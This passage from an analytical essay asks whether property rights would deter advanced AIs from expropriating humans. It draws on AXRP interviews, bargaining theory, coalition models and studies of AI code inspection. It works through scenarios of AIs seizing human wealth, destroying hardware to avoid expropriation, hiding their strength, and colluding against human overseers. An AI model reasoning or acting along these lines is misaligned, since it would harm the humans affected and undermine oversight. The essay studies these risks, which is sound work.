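Filan raised the possibility of such an end, in which engineers can get no more improvement out of each atom of matter. Assadi thought this was a long way off, and that even then the economy might keep changing through new ways of running companies or just through fashion. For example, the AIs best at making one kind of novelty bracelet might be out of work when children move on to another. He called this very speculative, and it isn't convincing, because an AI that can design a perfect engine could presumably learn to make a different bracelet.

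### Upgrades and retirement

AIs could also escape obsolescence through upgrades. If engineers can turn an A AI into a B AI, the upgraded AI keeps its savings and its job, and it has less reason to identify with the humans.

Assadi asked why engineers couldn't upgrade humans as well. Filan replied on AXRP that engineers can keep records of everything an AI learned from, inspect it more easily than a brain, and design it from the start to take upgrades, which evolution did not do with brains. A digital copy of a human brain would be easier to inspect but would keep the brain's original layout. Filan admitted that this was guesswork, and that AI progress so far had mostly meant bigger and more confusing systems.

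Assadi's question does not really show that the deterrent works. If engineers can upgrade only AIs, only humans become obsolete, so AIs have little to fear from the precedent of expropriating them. If engineers can upgrade both, humans still have work to sell and need the deterrent less. The deterrent protects humans best if engineers can't keep either up to date. AI developers have so far mostly replaced old models with new ones, which is closer to obsolescence than to upgrading, at least if the new model doesn't inherit the old one's goals and assets.

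Assadi also suggested that AIs might want to retire, and would then care about the safety of their savings even if progress stopped. Filan pointed out that anyone building an AI to do work would prefer that it not want to retire, and that people originally retired because they got old. Assadi answered that the prospect of retiring can make people work harder, as with startup founders who plan to get rich in ten years and then sail around the world, but he didn't want the argument to depend on this.

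On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson described an economy in which retirement does carry over to software. Emulations of human brains, running about a thousand times faster than the originals, would experience a century in about a month and then need to retire. But these emulations are copies of people, so they are weak evidence about AIs built in other ways.

Any goal that money can advance gives an AI a reason to want safe savings, so Assadi's argument doesn't require AIs to want leisure. For example, an obsolete AI that cares about paperclips could live on dividends, spending them on paperclips and on the electricity and computers it would need to run.

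Agents may not act on this kind of fear. Filan pointed out that people who expect AIs to become much more powerful than humans could stop killing weaker animals, such as pigs, in the hope of setting a good precedent. He thought that vegetarianism was more common among people who work on AI risk than in the general population, but that most of them still ate meat. Assadi replied that pigs don't practise restraint towards others either, and that most people have never thought about future AIs, whereas AIs will certainly know that better AIs are coming.

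His point about restraint fails, as Filan noticed, because in Assadi's own argument AIs spare humans because of what later AIs might do to the AIs themselves, regardless of how the humans behave. The point about awareness is better, but people who work on AI risk are aware of future AIs and mostly eat meat anyway, perhaps because they doubt that a future AI would care. A C AI could likewise doubt that D AIs will care what it did to humans.

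### Strikes and seized hardware

Filan described a workforce in which AIs that are safe from obsolescence do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40% and humans do none. The strong AIs would have no reason to fear being expropriated next. Assadi thought they might still leave humans' property alone, because taking it would worry the weaker AIs, who might strike or demand higher wages. The extra labour costs could exceed the value of the property.

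How much a strike would protect humans depends on how long it could last. Suppose the weaker AIs stop work and output falls by 40%. A permanent strike would make it unprofitable to rob humans who owned less than 40% of all wealth. But if the strong AIs could replace the strikers within a year, and they cared equally about each of the next 20 years, the average loss over that period would be only 2%. The strike would then protect humans only if they owned less than 2% of all wealth.

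Filan thought the strong AIs might get rid of the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. That makes conquest more attractive to AIs than to people, since Americans who took over Alaska could not fill it with copies of themselves.

Assadi answered that a computer is much easier to ruin than land. If the weaker AIs in a data centre knew they were about to be expropriated, they could destroy the hardware and themselves with it, leaving nothing to steal. Filan expected owners to guard computers better as they became more valuable. Assadi said that the opposite had happened so far: early computers were kept in locked rooms, but he had dropped his own many times. But that is true of the average computer, and the weaker AIs would mostly be in large data centres, which companies do guard. The two men agreed that the question was open.

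Assadi also replied that nobody wants to build an enormous model for a simple, repetitive job. If the best economy always uses some small models, strong AIs that killed the existing ones would have to build replacements. This is a good reason to think that strong AIs would keep needing small models, but not that they would need the existing ones. The replacements might own no property and know nothing of what had happened to the humans, and their makers could train them not to strike.

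### How large the fear would have to be

A simple example with invented numbers shows how large the risk of being expropriated next would have to be to deter AIs from seizing humans' wealth. Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth and equally strong AIs own the rest, 1 − h. If the AIs seize the humans' share and divide it equally, their total share rises to 1.

Two things can then go wrong. Output falls by a fraction d because owners invest less, and everyone's wealth falls with it. And with probability q, the AIs later lose everything to newer AIs that follow their example. On average they are left with (1 − q)(1 − d), so the seizure pays when

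(1 − q)(1 − d) > 1 − h.

If output doesn't fall, this simplifies to q < h. A 10% risk of being next cancels the gain when humans own 10% of everything, but it takes a 60% risk when they own 60%. The table gives the risk at which an AI no longer gains from seizure.

| Humans' share of wealth (h) | Output unchanged | Output falls 5% | Output falls 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | no risk needed | no risk needed |
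| 10% | 10% | 5.3% | no risk needed |
| 60% | 60% | 57.9% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 89.5% | 87.5% |

Alaska is in the top row, and humans would start near the bottom. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property regardless of the law, because they will earn more and invest it. If he is right, humans would move up the table over time, becoming safer as they became relatively poorer. AIs would be most tempted to expropriate humans early on, but at that stage they might still need human workers and might not be able to win a conflict.

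The formula makes the argument look stronger than it is, because it ignores timing. The AIs would get the humans' property now and lose it much later, if ever. Let w be the fraction of what an AI cares about that comes after the newer AIs arrive. With output unchanged, the AIs gain from the seizure when wq < h. If w is one fifth and humans own 10%, the risk has to reach 50% before it deters anyone. If humans own 60%, no risk is high enough. Even an AI that was certain to lose everything later would average 80 by seizing the property and 40 by holding back.

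It also matters who the later robbers are. In the formula they are newcomers, so their gains do not offset the original AIs' losses. If the original AIs robbed each other instead, each loss would be another AI's gain, and the average AI would be no worse off. Only waste or a dislike of risk would then deter them from the first robbery. People generally dislike big risks because losing everything hurts more than doubling their money helps. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might value the millionth as much as the first, in which case it would not mind the gamble.

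Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, derives a similar condition from bargaining theory. An AI that doesn't need humans or care about them will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if it would lose a larger fraction of its potential output in a conflict than the share of resources humans need to stay that well off. In the illustration above, the corresponding loss is 1 − (1 − q)(1 − d), and h takes the place of the share that humans need. The share they need could be much smaller than the share they own, since AI would let them get more from each unit of resources.

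Mohseni assumes that losses from conflict matter less as AIs become more capable, because the damage humans can do becomes smaller relative to output. The losses Assadi has in mind don't shrink this way. A 10% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of a tenth of an AI's wealth, however rich it gets. But this argument applies only if the AI has reason to fear other AIs, and Mohseni treats the AIs as a single party in most of the model.

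The two also disagree about law. Mohseni argues that once humans have no leverage, the enforcer will be either an AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about humans, or a constraint built into the AI. Assadi would say that an enforcing AI only has to care about its own property. Which view is right depends on whether AIs would take the robbery of humans as a warning that they could be robbed next.

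### When robbing people would be efficient

Katja Grace at first doubted that law could protect humans from much more powerful machines, though she later partly changed her mind. It seemed to her that a powerful creature would take a person's property whenever its value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded the value of anything the person might produce with it. Once an AI could replace the person cheaply and make much better use of the same resources, it would be efficient to kill the person too. She thought this might happen soon after AIs overtook humans.

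Suppose a man grows vegetables worth 5 on a plot that would be worth 100 to an AI as the site of a data centre, and that evicting him would cost 20. Robbery nets the AI 80, and the world loses only 5 worth of vegetables. But if the man is willing to sell the plot for 50, the AI can build the data centre without anyone spending 20 on an eviction. Robbery is therefore less efficient when owners are willing to sell or rent. It is still better for the AI, which pays 20 instead of 50, so efficiency alone won't protect the man. He also may not be willing to sell some things, like his home and the food he eats, at any price the AI would offer.

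Grace's own answer was that this reasoning covers one AI dealing with one person, and the situation is different when there are many of each. She described law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. An AI that wanted the group to abandon humans would have to win over a majority before anyone reported it. The AIs it approached could be punished just for keeping quiet, and a bigger conspiracy would be easier to notice. If the plot worked, its members would belong to a smaller group that had just robbed a minority and might do it again. Some of them might be confident of always ending up on the winning side, but everyone who lacks that confidence makes a majority harder to put together.

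Suppose, for instance, that the humans are gone and ten equally strong groups of AIs remain, and that any majority can rob the rest. Six groups rob the other four. Four of those six then rob the other two, three of those four rob the other one, and two of those three rob the last one. Two groups now own everything and eight own nothing. A group that saw this coming might well refuse to help with the first robbery.

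This argument doesn't depend on human nature, but Grace recognised that some of what keeps people safe today does. Working adults could vote to take pensioners' savings, and they don't partly because they love their parents. To separate the effect of law from that of sympathy, she suggested looking at people whom few others would mind robbing, such as criminals and members of hated minorities. Others often treat them terribly, but her impression, which she had not looked into in depth, was that they usually still fare much better than they would without law.

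Her argument is weaker if power is concentrated. Three AIs that together were as strong as everyone else combined could agree on a robbery much more easily than millions of AIs could.

### One robbery leading to another

Fear of a chain reaction is supposed to deter the first expropriation, but the possibility of a chain reaction also means that one reckless AI could do a great deal of harm. Filan suggested that each AI might have, say, a 0.5% chance of expropriating someone even though it was a bad idea. If those chances are independent, at least one attempt is more likely than not among 140 such AIs. Once one AI has broken the norm, the others have less reason to keep to it. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, and said that AIs might police each other to protect the system.

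Some of Mohseni's results are relevant to that reply. Suppose that an AI that respects human property keeps 90 of every 100 units of resources and leaves humans 10, that a robber AI keeps all 100, and that AIs multiply in proportion to what they keep. Suppose also that monitors catch half of the robbers and confiscate 40% of the resources of those they catch. Robbers then lose 20 units on average, more than the 10 they gain by robbing, so they die out.

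If the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, and robbers don't report each other, the monitors catch fewer robbers as robbers become more common. Once half the population are robbers, the average penalty falls to 10%. Beyond that point robbery is profitable, and the robbers take over. If humans had 60 units in every 100, even a 20% penalty would never have been enough to deter robbery. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch, which would be difficult if humans could no longer understand what AIs were doing.

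### The conditions the argument needs

Several things have to hold at once for the fear of being next to protect human owners:

- **AIs own property and keep the same goals over time.** Assadi says that it would make no sense to give property rights to a model like Claude 4.5 Opus, which Anthropic released in late 2025. He has in mind AIs whose desires persist across many situations.
- **There are many AIs at different levels of ability.** No single AI, and no small group that acts as one, can do without all the others.
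- **The AIs that could carry out a seizure expect to become obsolete, or need the labour of AIs that do.** They also care enough about the distant future for this to matter to them.
- **They see the robbery of humans as a precedent.** If they regard humans as a special case, the fear disappears.
- **The risk and the lost output outweigh the humans' share.** This is hardest to satisfy while humans own most things.
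- **Few AIs hate humans.** A hostile AI might accept a loss in order to hurt them. Filan wondered whether teaching AIs human values could make this more likely, because an AI that thinks about humans all the time has more opportunity to dislike them. Assadi found the idea plausible but didn't believe it.

Even if all of this held, it would protect only against losing everything. Assadi expects wars and revolutions to continue and some people to lose property in them.

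He told AXRP that the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement would be around 5 to 10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. The main danger he named was a fast takeoff, by one AI or by a tightly coordinated society of them. In *The case for AI property rights*, he also puts the chance of such a runaway software improvement at 5 to 10%. He therefore seems to think the argument would almost always work if progress were slower and there were many AIs. That is a lot of confidence in a deterrent that is weakest while humans still own most of the wealth.

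## What happens when power shifts between owners

Humans would own most of the world's wealth just as they were losing the power to defend it. Other owners have faced sudden changes in who could take whose property, and the gold miners of California left good records of one such change.

### Claims in the California gold fields

James Marshall found gold at John Sutter's sawmill in January 1848, days before the treaty that transferred California from Mexico to the United States. The American military governor soon abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mining land and did not replace them. He could hardly have enforced new ones, because soldiers earned $7 a month and many deserted for the mines. Umbeck (1977), in *The California Gold Rush*, used this period to study how armed people handle property when no government assigns it.

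In 1848, California gold miners mostly worked without exclusive claims to land, and Umbeck found no agreement from that year that granted one. Gold-bearing land was plentiful, and a miner who felt crowded could move upstream more easily than he could fight. On the richest spots, four or five men might dig within a circle six feet wide, each racing to get the gold out first. Umbeck argues that people put up with sharing land this way until it becomes valuable enough to justify the trouble of negotiating claims and guarding them.

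Tens of thousands of people arrived in the California goldfields in 1849. Miners on crowded ground called a meeting, elected a chairman and voted on how large a claim each of them could have. At Jackass Gulch, a claim could be up to 100 feet square, and a jury of five settled disputes. A miner lost his claim if he left it for five days while there was water to work it, unless he was ill or had another good excuse. As long as he kept to the rules, his neighbours would help him drive off intruders.

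Umbeck has good evidence that miners treated these claims as property. They spent heavily on ditches and sluices that would earn nothing for months or years, and they paid thousands of dollars for each other's richer claims. Congress let them apply for federal title in 1866, but by the end of 1867 they had applied for title to only four claims.

The rules seem to have reflected which side could win a fight. Umbeck collected nearly 200 of these agreements, and a majority vote had settled the terms of every one. If miners were about equally good fighters, he reasons, the larger side would have won a fight, so a vote gave the same result without one. He later published a general theory of how property rights form, *Might Makes Rights* (1981). He found only one case where newcomers outnumbered the claim holders of a whole district. The newcomers voted to cut claims to 40 feet, and the owners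 had to accept it.

The newcomers still listed all the miners by date of arrival and let the earliest choose first, so the original owners presumably kept smaller claims. Force alone doesn't explain this, since the majority could have made the original owners choose last. Perhaps each voter expected another crowd to come down the river and wanted early arrival to bring some advantage. Majority voting may also have been a habit that people brought from home, and we can't distinguish habit from force using the agreements alone.

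Sutter came closest to being a rentier. He promised the Native people near the mill $200 worth of goods a year if they respected his property, and used this agreement to charge miners up to half the gold they found, and later a third. In the summer of 1848 a party from Oregon refused to pay, and he stopped collecting. The later mining rules would not have restored his income, because they required people to work their claims. A human who lived on dividends from an AI-run factory would have the same trouble under a similar rule.

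Other historians doubt that claims were secure even for people who worked them. Clay and Wright argue in *Gold Rush Legacy* that claims were much less secure than most other land, and that taking over someone else's claim became the most common way to get one. The rules often favoured the intruder if he would use the ground sooner. *Order Without Law* adds that the mining codes gave as much attention to the rights of claim-jumpers as to those of holders, and that this led to constant insecurity and litigation.

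*Real Property, Spontaneous Order, and Norms in the Gold Mines* gives a more favourable account, based on eyewitnesses. In this account, claims were stable because claim holders reasonably expected one another to stand up for their rights, which is how Robert Sugden explained the driftwood piles in Yorkshire. Under either account, an owner who was both idle and weak had little protection. His neighbours could lawfully take ground he wasn't working and would have no reason to expect a fight.

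### Why a rising power cannot promise to stay generous

The Californian claim holders could do little once the crowd had arrived. If they had expected it, they might have tried to block the trail while they still could.

War destroys things, so there is usually a division of the goods that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why rational parties would ever fail to agree on one. One of his answers is a **commitment problem**, in which a party cannot make a promise that it will still want to keep when circumstances change. Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several apparently different kinds of war share this cause, and that large, rapid shifts in power create the danger.

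Suppose humans and AIs divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and both value a payoff next period at 0.9 times the same payoff now (the δ of the repeated game). The whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A war would permanently give the winner the whole stream but destroy 20% of its value, leaving 8. Humans would win a war now with probability 0.6.

If that probability never changed, war would be worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 to the humans and 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 to the AIs. Both sides would prefer to war any permanent deal that gave humans between 0.48 and 0.68 of the prize in each period. An even split would be worth 5 to each. Even if the AIs gave humans the 4.8 they would need to accept peace, the AIs would keep 5.2. That is 2 more than they could expect from war, because war would destroy 2. Powell shows that this holds generally when both sides know each other's strength and nothing is shifting.

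Now suppose that the AIs are improving, and from the next period on humans would win with probability 0.05. War would then be worth only 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 to them, so the AIs would have no reason to leave them more than that. The best the AIs can credibly offer is the whole of this period's prize, followed by a future worth 0.4:

1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.36

Fighting now is worth 4.8, so the humans fight. Both sides would have been better off with the even split, and the AIs might sincerely offer it. But the humans know that the AIs would no longer want to honour it one period later. Powell describes the declining side as locking in a higher payoff while it still can.

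A slower shift can remove the reason to fight. The AIs can hand over at most one period's prize before the humans weaken further, so peace survives the first step only if the humans' chance of winning is still at least about 0.53 in the next period. At that pace, the fall from 0.6 to 0.05 takes six periods. War could be avoided if the humans received nearly the whole prize during the shift, even though they would have almost nothing afterward. There are few historical cases to check this against. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls large and rapid economic shifts between states "exceedingly rare", and a fast takeoff would be much larger and faster than any of them.

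In this example, the humans attack. They might shut AIs down or confiscate their property, and AIs that expected this would have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein use a game with a similar danger to argue for AI rights. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to states instead, one of which might attack before a rival builds a superintelligence.

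The declining side could also be an AI. Assadi expects an AI that will soon be obsolete to respect human property, in the hope that its successors will respect its own. But restraint makes sense only if it changes what the successors do, and the commitment problem suggests that the AI might instead take as much as it can while it can. This would be especially tempting for an AI that could turn what it took into something no successor would bother to take, such as paperclips.

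The two sides could bargain over the shift itself. Humans could hand over control of power plants and security systems in stages, and AIs could accept limits on how fast they expand. This would help if each side could check what the other was doing. But Powell counts disputes over things that affect future bargaining power among the causes of war, because a concession today strengthens the other side and leads to further demands. Property rights for AIs might be such a concession, since an AI with money can buy computers and hire guards.

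Powell also describes a reason to fight that doesn't need any shift in power: guarding an agreement forever can leave a side worse off than a war. Suppose the humans have their even split and their chance of winning stays at 0.6, but they must spend 0.1 per period on defences to make the AIs keep to the agreement. They are left with 0.4 per period, worth 4 in total, while a war that ended the threat for good would be worth 4.8.

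### When fear of the next purge protects the weakest

With only two sides, the weaker one has no potential allies. In "Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies" (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied larger groups and asked which coalition would end up in control when no court or constitution stops members from purging each other. A **coalition** is a group of agents that act together, here to defend or seize property.

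Each member has a number that measures its power. Any faction with more than half of the group's total power can expel the others, who lose everything and never return. Members want above all to stay in, and then to share with as few others as possible. They also think ahead, so a group is stable if no faction within it is both strong enough to expel the rest and stable on its own.

The definition refers to itself, so the smallest groups are the easiest place to start. A single agent is stable because there is nobody else to expel. A pair with unequal power is never stable, because the stronger member has more than half of the total power and can expel the weaker one.

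Now take three members with powers 2, 3 and 4. The total is 9, so a faction needs more than 4.5. No member has that much alone, but any two together do.

| Members who plot together | Combined power | What happens after the purge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 3 expels 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 6 | 4 expels 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 4 expels 3 |

Any plot to remove a member would succeed if it had the help of another member who would be the next victim. That member refuses, and its partner is too weak to act alone, so all three stay, including the weakest. This is the most exact form of Assadi's "first they came for the humans", and it works without sympathy or law.

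With powers 3, 4, 5 and 0.1, the result is different:

1. The total is 12.1, so a faction needs more than 6.05 to expel the others.
2. The three strongest members have 12 between them, which is plenty.
3. If they were alone, they would need more than 6 to carry out another purge. None of them has that.
4. Any two of them would have enough, with 7, 8 or 9. But the stronger would then expel the weaker, so the weaker one refuses, as before.
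5. The three are therefore stable on their own, and they can expel the fourth without putting themselves at risk.

The strong members fear each other as much in this example as in the first, but their fear doesn't help the fourth member, because they can agree to stop after expelling it. Fear of being next protects a weak member only if the group would be unstable without that member. This follows from the definition, because nothing deters the others from expelling the weak member if they have more than half of the power and would be stable alone.

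Instability among the other owners is necessary for a weak owner to be protected, but it isn't enough. Two AIs with powers 3 and 4 are unstable as a pair, and adding a human with power 0.1 changes nothing, because 4 is still more than 3 + 0.1. The human matters only if the AIs' powers differ by less than 0.1. Suppose they are 5 and 4.95. Without the human, the stronger AI would expel the weaker one. With the human present, the stronger AI no longer has a majority, because 5 is less than 4.95 + 0.1, and the three form a stable group. The weaker AI then has a strong reason to defend the human.

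A human in this position is safe as long as their power is greater than the gap in power between the two AIs. If both AIs became a hundred times as powerful, they would have 500 and 495, a gap of 5. The human's 0.1 would then be too small to affect the outcome, and the stronger AI would expel both of the others. Humans could therefore lose their protection without becoming any weaker.

Having more AIs doesn't guarantee safety either. In the example that followed from Grace's argument, ten groups of AIs robbed each other until only two owned anything. In the coalition model, the robbery can stop earlier. If the groups differ slightly in strength, any three of them are stable, for the same reason as before. Four, five or six are not, because the strongest three would have more than half of the power and could expel the rest. In a group of seven, no three have a majority, and any larger faction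 that did would break up again. So seven groups could rob the other three and safely stop there, which means a cautious AI could join a plot of seven even though it would turn down a plot of six.

### What the coalition model leaves out

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin built their model to explain who holds power in a dictatorship. It omits features of an economy, and some of these could help a weak owner.

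The most obvious omission from the simplest version of the model is production, since members share a fixed amount of goods in proportion to their power. The fourth member in the second example would have less than 1% of the goods, so the others would be worse off if expelling it reduced output by even 1%. But its share is small only because the model matches wealth to power. The danger for humans is that they would have little power but most of the wealth, and then a small loss of output would not deter anyone from expelling them. Rulers also give up output to stay in power. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) lists hiring loyalists for jobs that require competence among the common patterns in dictatorships.

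The model also leaves out reputation. Everyone in it knows how strong the others are and what they would do, so nobody learns anything from a purge. Assadi's argument requires that robbing humans make later robberies more likely. That could happen if AIs were unsure whether the others would rob a weak owner whenever it was safe. Seeing humans robbed would remove that doubt, but an AI that already expected the others to act this way would learn little.

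The third omission is uncertainty about future power, which defenders of human property rely on heavily. In the model, members with power 3, 4 and 5 are safe with each other forever. Suppose instead that the strongest member's hardware becomes outdated and its power falls from 5 to 0.1. The member with 4 then has more power than the other two combined and takes everything. Before they knew whose hardware would fail, all three would have had reason to want a rule protecting weak owners, much as people buy fire insurance before they know whose house will burn.

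The commitment problem returns after the fire. The member with 4 is now the stronger one and no longer wants the insurance. It will keep to the rule only if it could still become weak later and breaking the rule now would leave it unprotected then.

Whether the risk of falling behind deters an AI from robbing the humans depends on the size of that risk and how much the humans own. Suppose an AI earns 1 per period and, as before, values the next period's income at 0.9 times this period's. If everyone respects weak owners, its income is worth 10 whether or not it falls behind. If it helps to rob the humans, it earns more, but others will take everything it has as soon as it falls behind. With a 10% chance of that in each period, the weight on the next period's income drops from 0.9 to 0.81, and an income of 1 is worth 1/0.19, or about 5.3. The robbery would then have to raise the AI's income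 by 90% to make up the difference. If all AIs gained equally, the humans would have to own more than about 47% of everything for the robbery to leave the AI better off. With a 1% chance of falling behind, that figure drops to about 8%.

Here too, the deterrent is too weak while humans own most things, unless AIs fall behind very quickly. Even these figures overstate the deterrent, because they assume that one robbery ends all respect for weak owners and that nobody would otherwise rob them.

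Uncertainty can also start fights. The insurance argument works only if AIs are equally ignorant about who will be strong later, whereas Fearon's work deals with parties that have private information about themselves. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced its strength, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined the plan. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan attacked. An AI that had become stronger than its rivals realised would have a similar reason to keep its strength secret.

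Finally, the model has no new entrants, although developers release new AIs all the time. Assadi's argument depends on entrants because they make an AI's obsolescence likely. But the current AIs might combine against a newcomer. Suppose a newcomer with power 10 joins members with power 3, 4 and 5. It is stronger than any two of them, but together the three have 12 out of 22, and they are stable without it. They can expel it and the humans at the same time.

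If the newcomer had a power of 20, it would outweigh everyone else combined and could take everything, regardless of how the others had treated the humans. The possibility of newcomers restrains the current AIs only if they can't keep newcomers out and expect them to spare owners who had spared others. No group of claim holders in California could close the rivers to newcomers, but a coalition of AIs that controlled the data centres might be able to keep new AIs out, because a new AI would need the coalition's computers to run.

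## Whether AIs could agree on rules that leave humans out

The bus driver's neighbours follow the painted numbers because each expects the others to do the same. They could just as well follow a rule that gave parking spaces only to people under 60, and the driver would lose all twelve of his. AIs that shared a property system with humans could also settle on a new rule. Assadi accepts this in *The case for AI property rights*, and says his argument works only if the AIs would lose more than they gained by changing to another focal point. He considers three rules that would leave humans out: one dominant AI owns everything, only AIs with superhuman powers of coordination own things, or all AIs own things and humans don't.

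### One AI that owns everything

Owners respect each other's property partly because they need each other. When one of the two trading firms in the repeated game emptied its neighbour's warehouse, it lost business afterwards. An AI that ran its own mines, power stations and chip factories would have no business to lose and would not need other agents' trust. Assadi agrees that such an AI would have no practical reason to respect others' property, which is why his argument excludes a fast takeoff.

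The dominant AI could consist of many programs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the site that supplements their book on superintelligence. They count any amount of machinery as one AI if it doesn't seriously compete with itself, so a million copies working towards the same end would be a single owner. They find it hard to say whether one AI would come to dominate, and say several AIs might fuse their minds to avoid spending resources on competition. Assadi said on AXRP that he saw no point in merging minds, but avoiding that competition would be a reason to do it.

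People who expect one AI to pull far ahead usually imagine a feedback loop in which better software speeds up AI research, which in turn produces better software. Software can improve a lot. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

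Assadi uses a model of this loop by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. In it, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of effort takes less time than the last only if r is above 1. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the total effort first doubles in 12 months. If r is 2, the software is then four times as efficient, so the AIs work four times as fast. The next doubling takes twice as much work, so it takes 6 months, and the one after that takes 3. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, but some physical limit would stop it first. If r is 0.5, the second doubling takes about 17 months and the third takes 24, so progress slows.

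Assadi calls the estimates of r extremely noisy. He thinks the most reliable one comes from computer chess, where the research group Epoch could count actual changes to a chess program. Other estimates used stand-ins for research effort, such as the number of computer science degrees that British universities awarded. The chess estimate was also the lowest. For soybean yields, r seems to be below 1, and for semiconductors it may be between 2.5 and 5.

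He thinks there is about an even chance that r for AI has exceeded 1 in recent years. But those years also brought far more chips and data, and a runaway in software would happen too fast for anyone to build many more chips. The AIs would have to produce their own data, which he thinks could work for chess but not for geography. He therefore puts the chance of a runaway at 5 to 10%.

Since he wrote the essay, economists have tried to measure the feedback more directly. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the amount of training hardware stopped growing. Because ideas tend to get harder to find, each gain in ability has to speed up research enough to compensate. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and calculate that each extra point would have to make AI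 research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the figure has been 9% since coding agents appeared. After a ten-point gain, research would be about 2.4 times as productive at 9% a point, compared with 4 times at 15%.

On that measure, AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself, but the 9% figure has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the nine authors call the calculation very loose and a first draft. They list things that could cut an acceleration short, such as shortages of data or of computing power for experiments. They don't think the evidence for any of these is overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

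AIs might also get much better at AI research without getting much better at anything else. An AI like that would still depend on others for electricity and chips, at least for a while, so it would have some reason to stay on good terms with them.

In tests so far, AIs have made modest contributions to AI research. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 on speeding up the training of a small language model, a task on which programmers had already achieved a 33-fold speed-up in 82 steps. METR's very uncertain estimate was that people needed about $2,500 worth of work for each further 1% speed-up, so $10,000 of their work would yield about 4%. The Decoder reported that the AIs made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples, and starts from a common complaint that the agents only take the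 low-hanging fruit. But the METR test started from a record set in March 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from using chatbots that wrote short snippets of code to using agents that write whole files.

This evidence fits Assadi's view that no runaway was under way. It gives less support to a figure as low as 5% for the years ahead, because the feedback has been getting stronger. Even a runaway wouldn't necessarily leave one AI with everything, because several developers could reach that point at about the same time. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked about two milder cases, in which one AI pulls ahead slowly or twenty race ahead together. Assadi thought both were more dangerous than gradual progress by many AIs but less dangerous than one AI racing ahead alone.

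### AIs that can check each other's intentions

Many AIs could act like a single agent if they trusted each other completely. Private information and the inability to make binding commitments are two of the main obstacles to agreement between rational parties. AIs that overcame both would have little need for the current property system, because it exists largely to help agents who can't fully trust each other.

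If AIs could inspect each other's minds, they might also stop fearing that they would be robbed next. An AI that sees others rob humans may infer that they might rob it too, but Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs might be able to check each other's intentions directly. Assadi nearly concedes this, since he expects the deterrent to work as long as AIs still predict each other's behaviour from past behaviour.

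This could reverse the result of the earlier example with invented numbers. In that example, with output unchanged, AIs gained from seizing the humans' wealth if the humans' share of all wealth was larger than the risk of being robbed next. If humans own 10% and the risk is 20%, the AIs hold back. If inspection cuts the risk by three quarters, to 5%, the AIs gain from the seizure.

In theory, programs that read each other's code can cooperate even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, if each cooperates only when it can prove that the other will. Two copies of such a program will both cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. Each needs a proof about the other, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb keeps this from being circular.

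Those programs have complete information about each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examined programs with only partial information. It simulated populations of eight simple programs, in which the ones that scored well became more common. Transparency ranged from 0, where a program had no information about its partner, to 1, where it could identify its partner exactly. When programs required 80% confidence before cooperating, no population reached full cooperation at a transparency of 0.47, and every population did at 0.48. When they required 50%, the threshold was 0.14. When they required certainty, they needed full transparency. Duclaux and colleagues treat this cooperation as a model of AIs colluding against human overseers, and collusion against human owners would look much the same.

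They also proved that inspection does not change the stable outcomes if each player can swap its program for another that looks the same to its opponent but acts differently. Ordinary testing has this weakness, because a program can behave well on every test and still cheat in a situation the tests left out.

Language models can already read ordinary code and predict, with some accuracy, whether a program will cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models 239 programs written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, or 84% when the researchers scrambled all the names in the code. Newer models would probably do better. But 88% accuracy is not very good for a conspirator, because an AI that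 checked ten partners would misjudge at least one of them about 72% of the time.

The researchers then had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play for them. Before each new round, an agent could read its opponent's last program and the record of play. The researchers told some agents to avoid exploiting others, some to deceive where it helped, and the rest to score as many points as possible. The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. When the researchers simulated a population in which successful types spread, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over in the prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, where players could grab coins at each other's expense, the agents told only to score points took over.

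The agents' programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first round and relied more on the record of play in later rounds. Past behaviour was apparently still useful to agents that could read code, which slightly supports Assadi's view.

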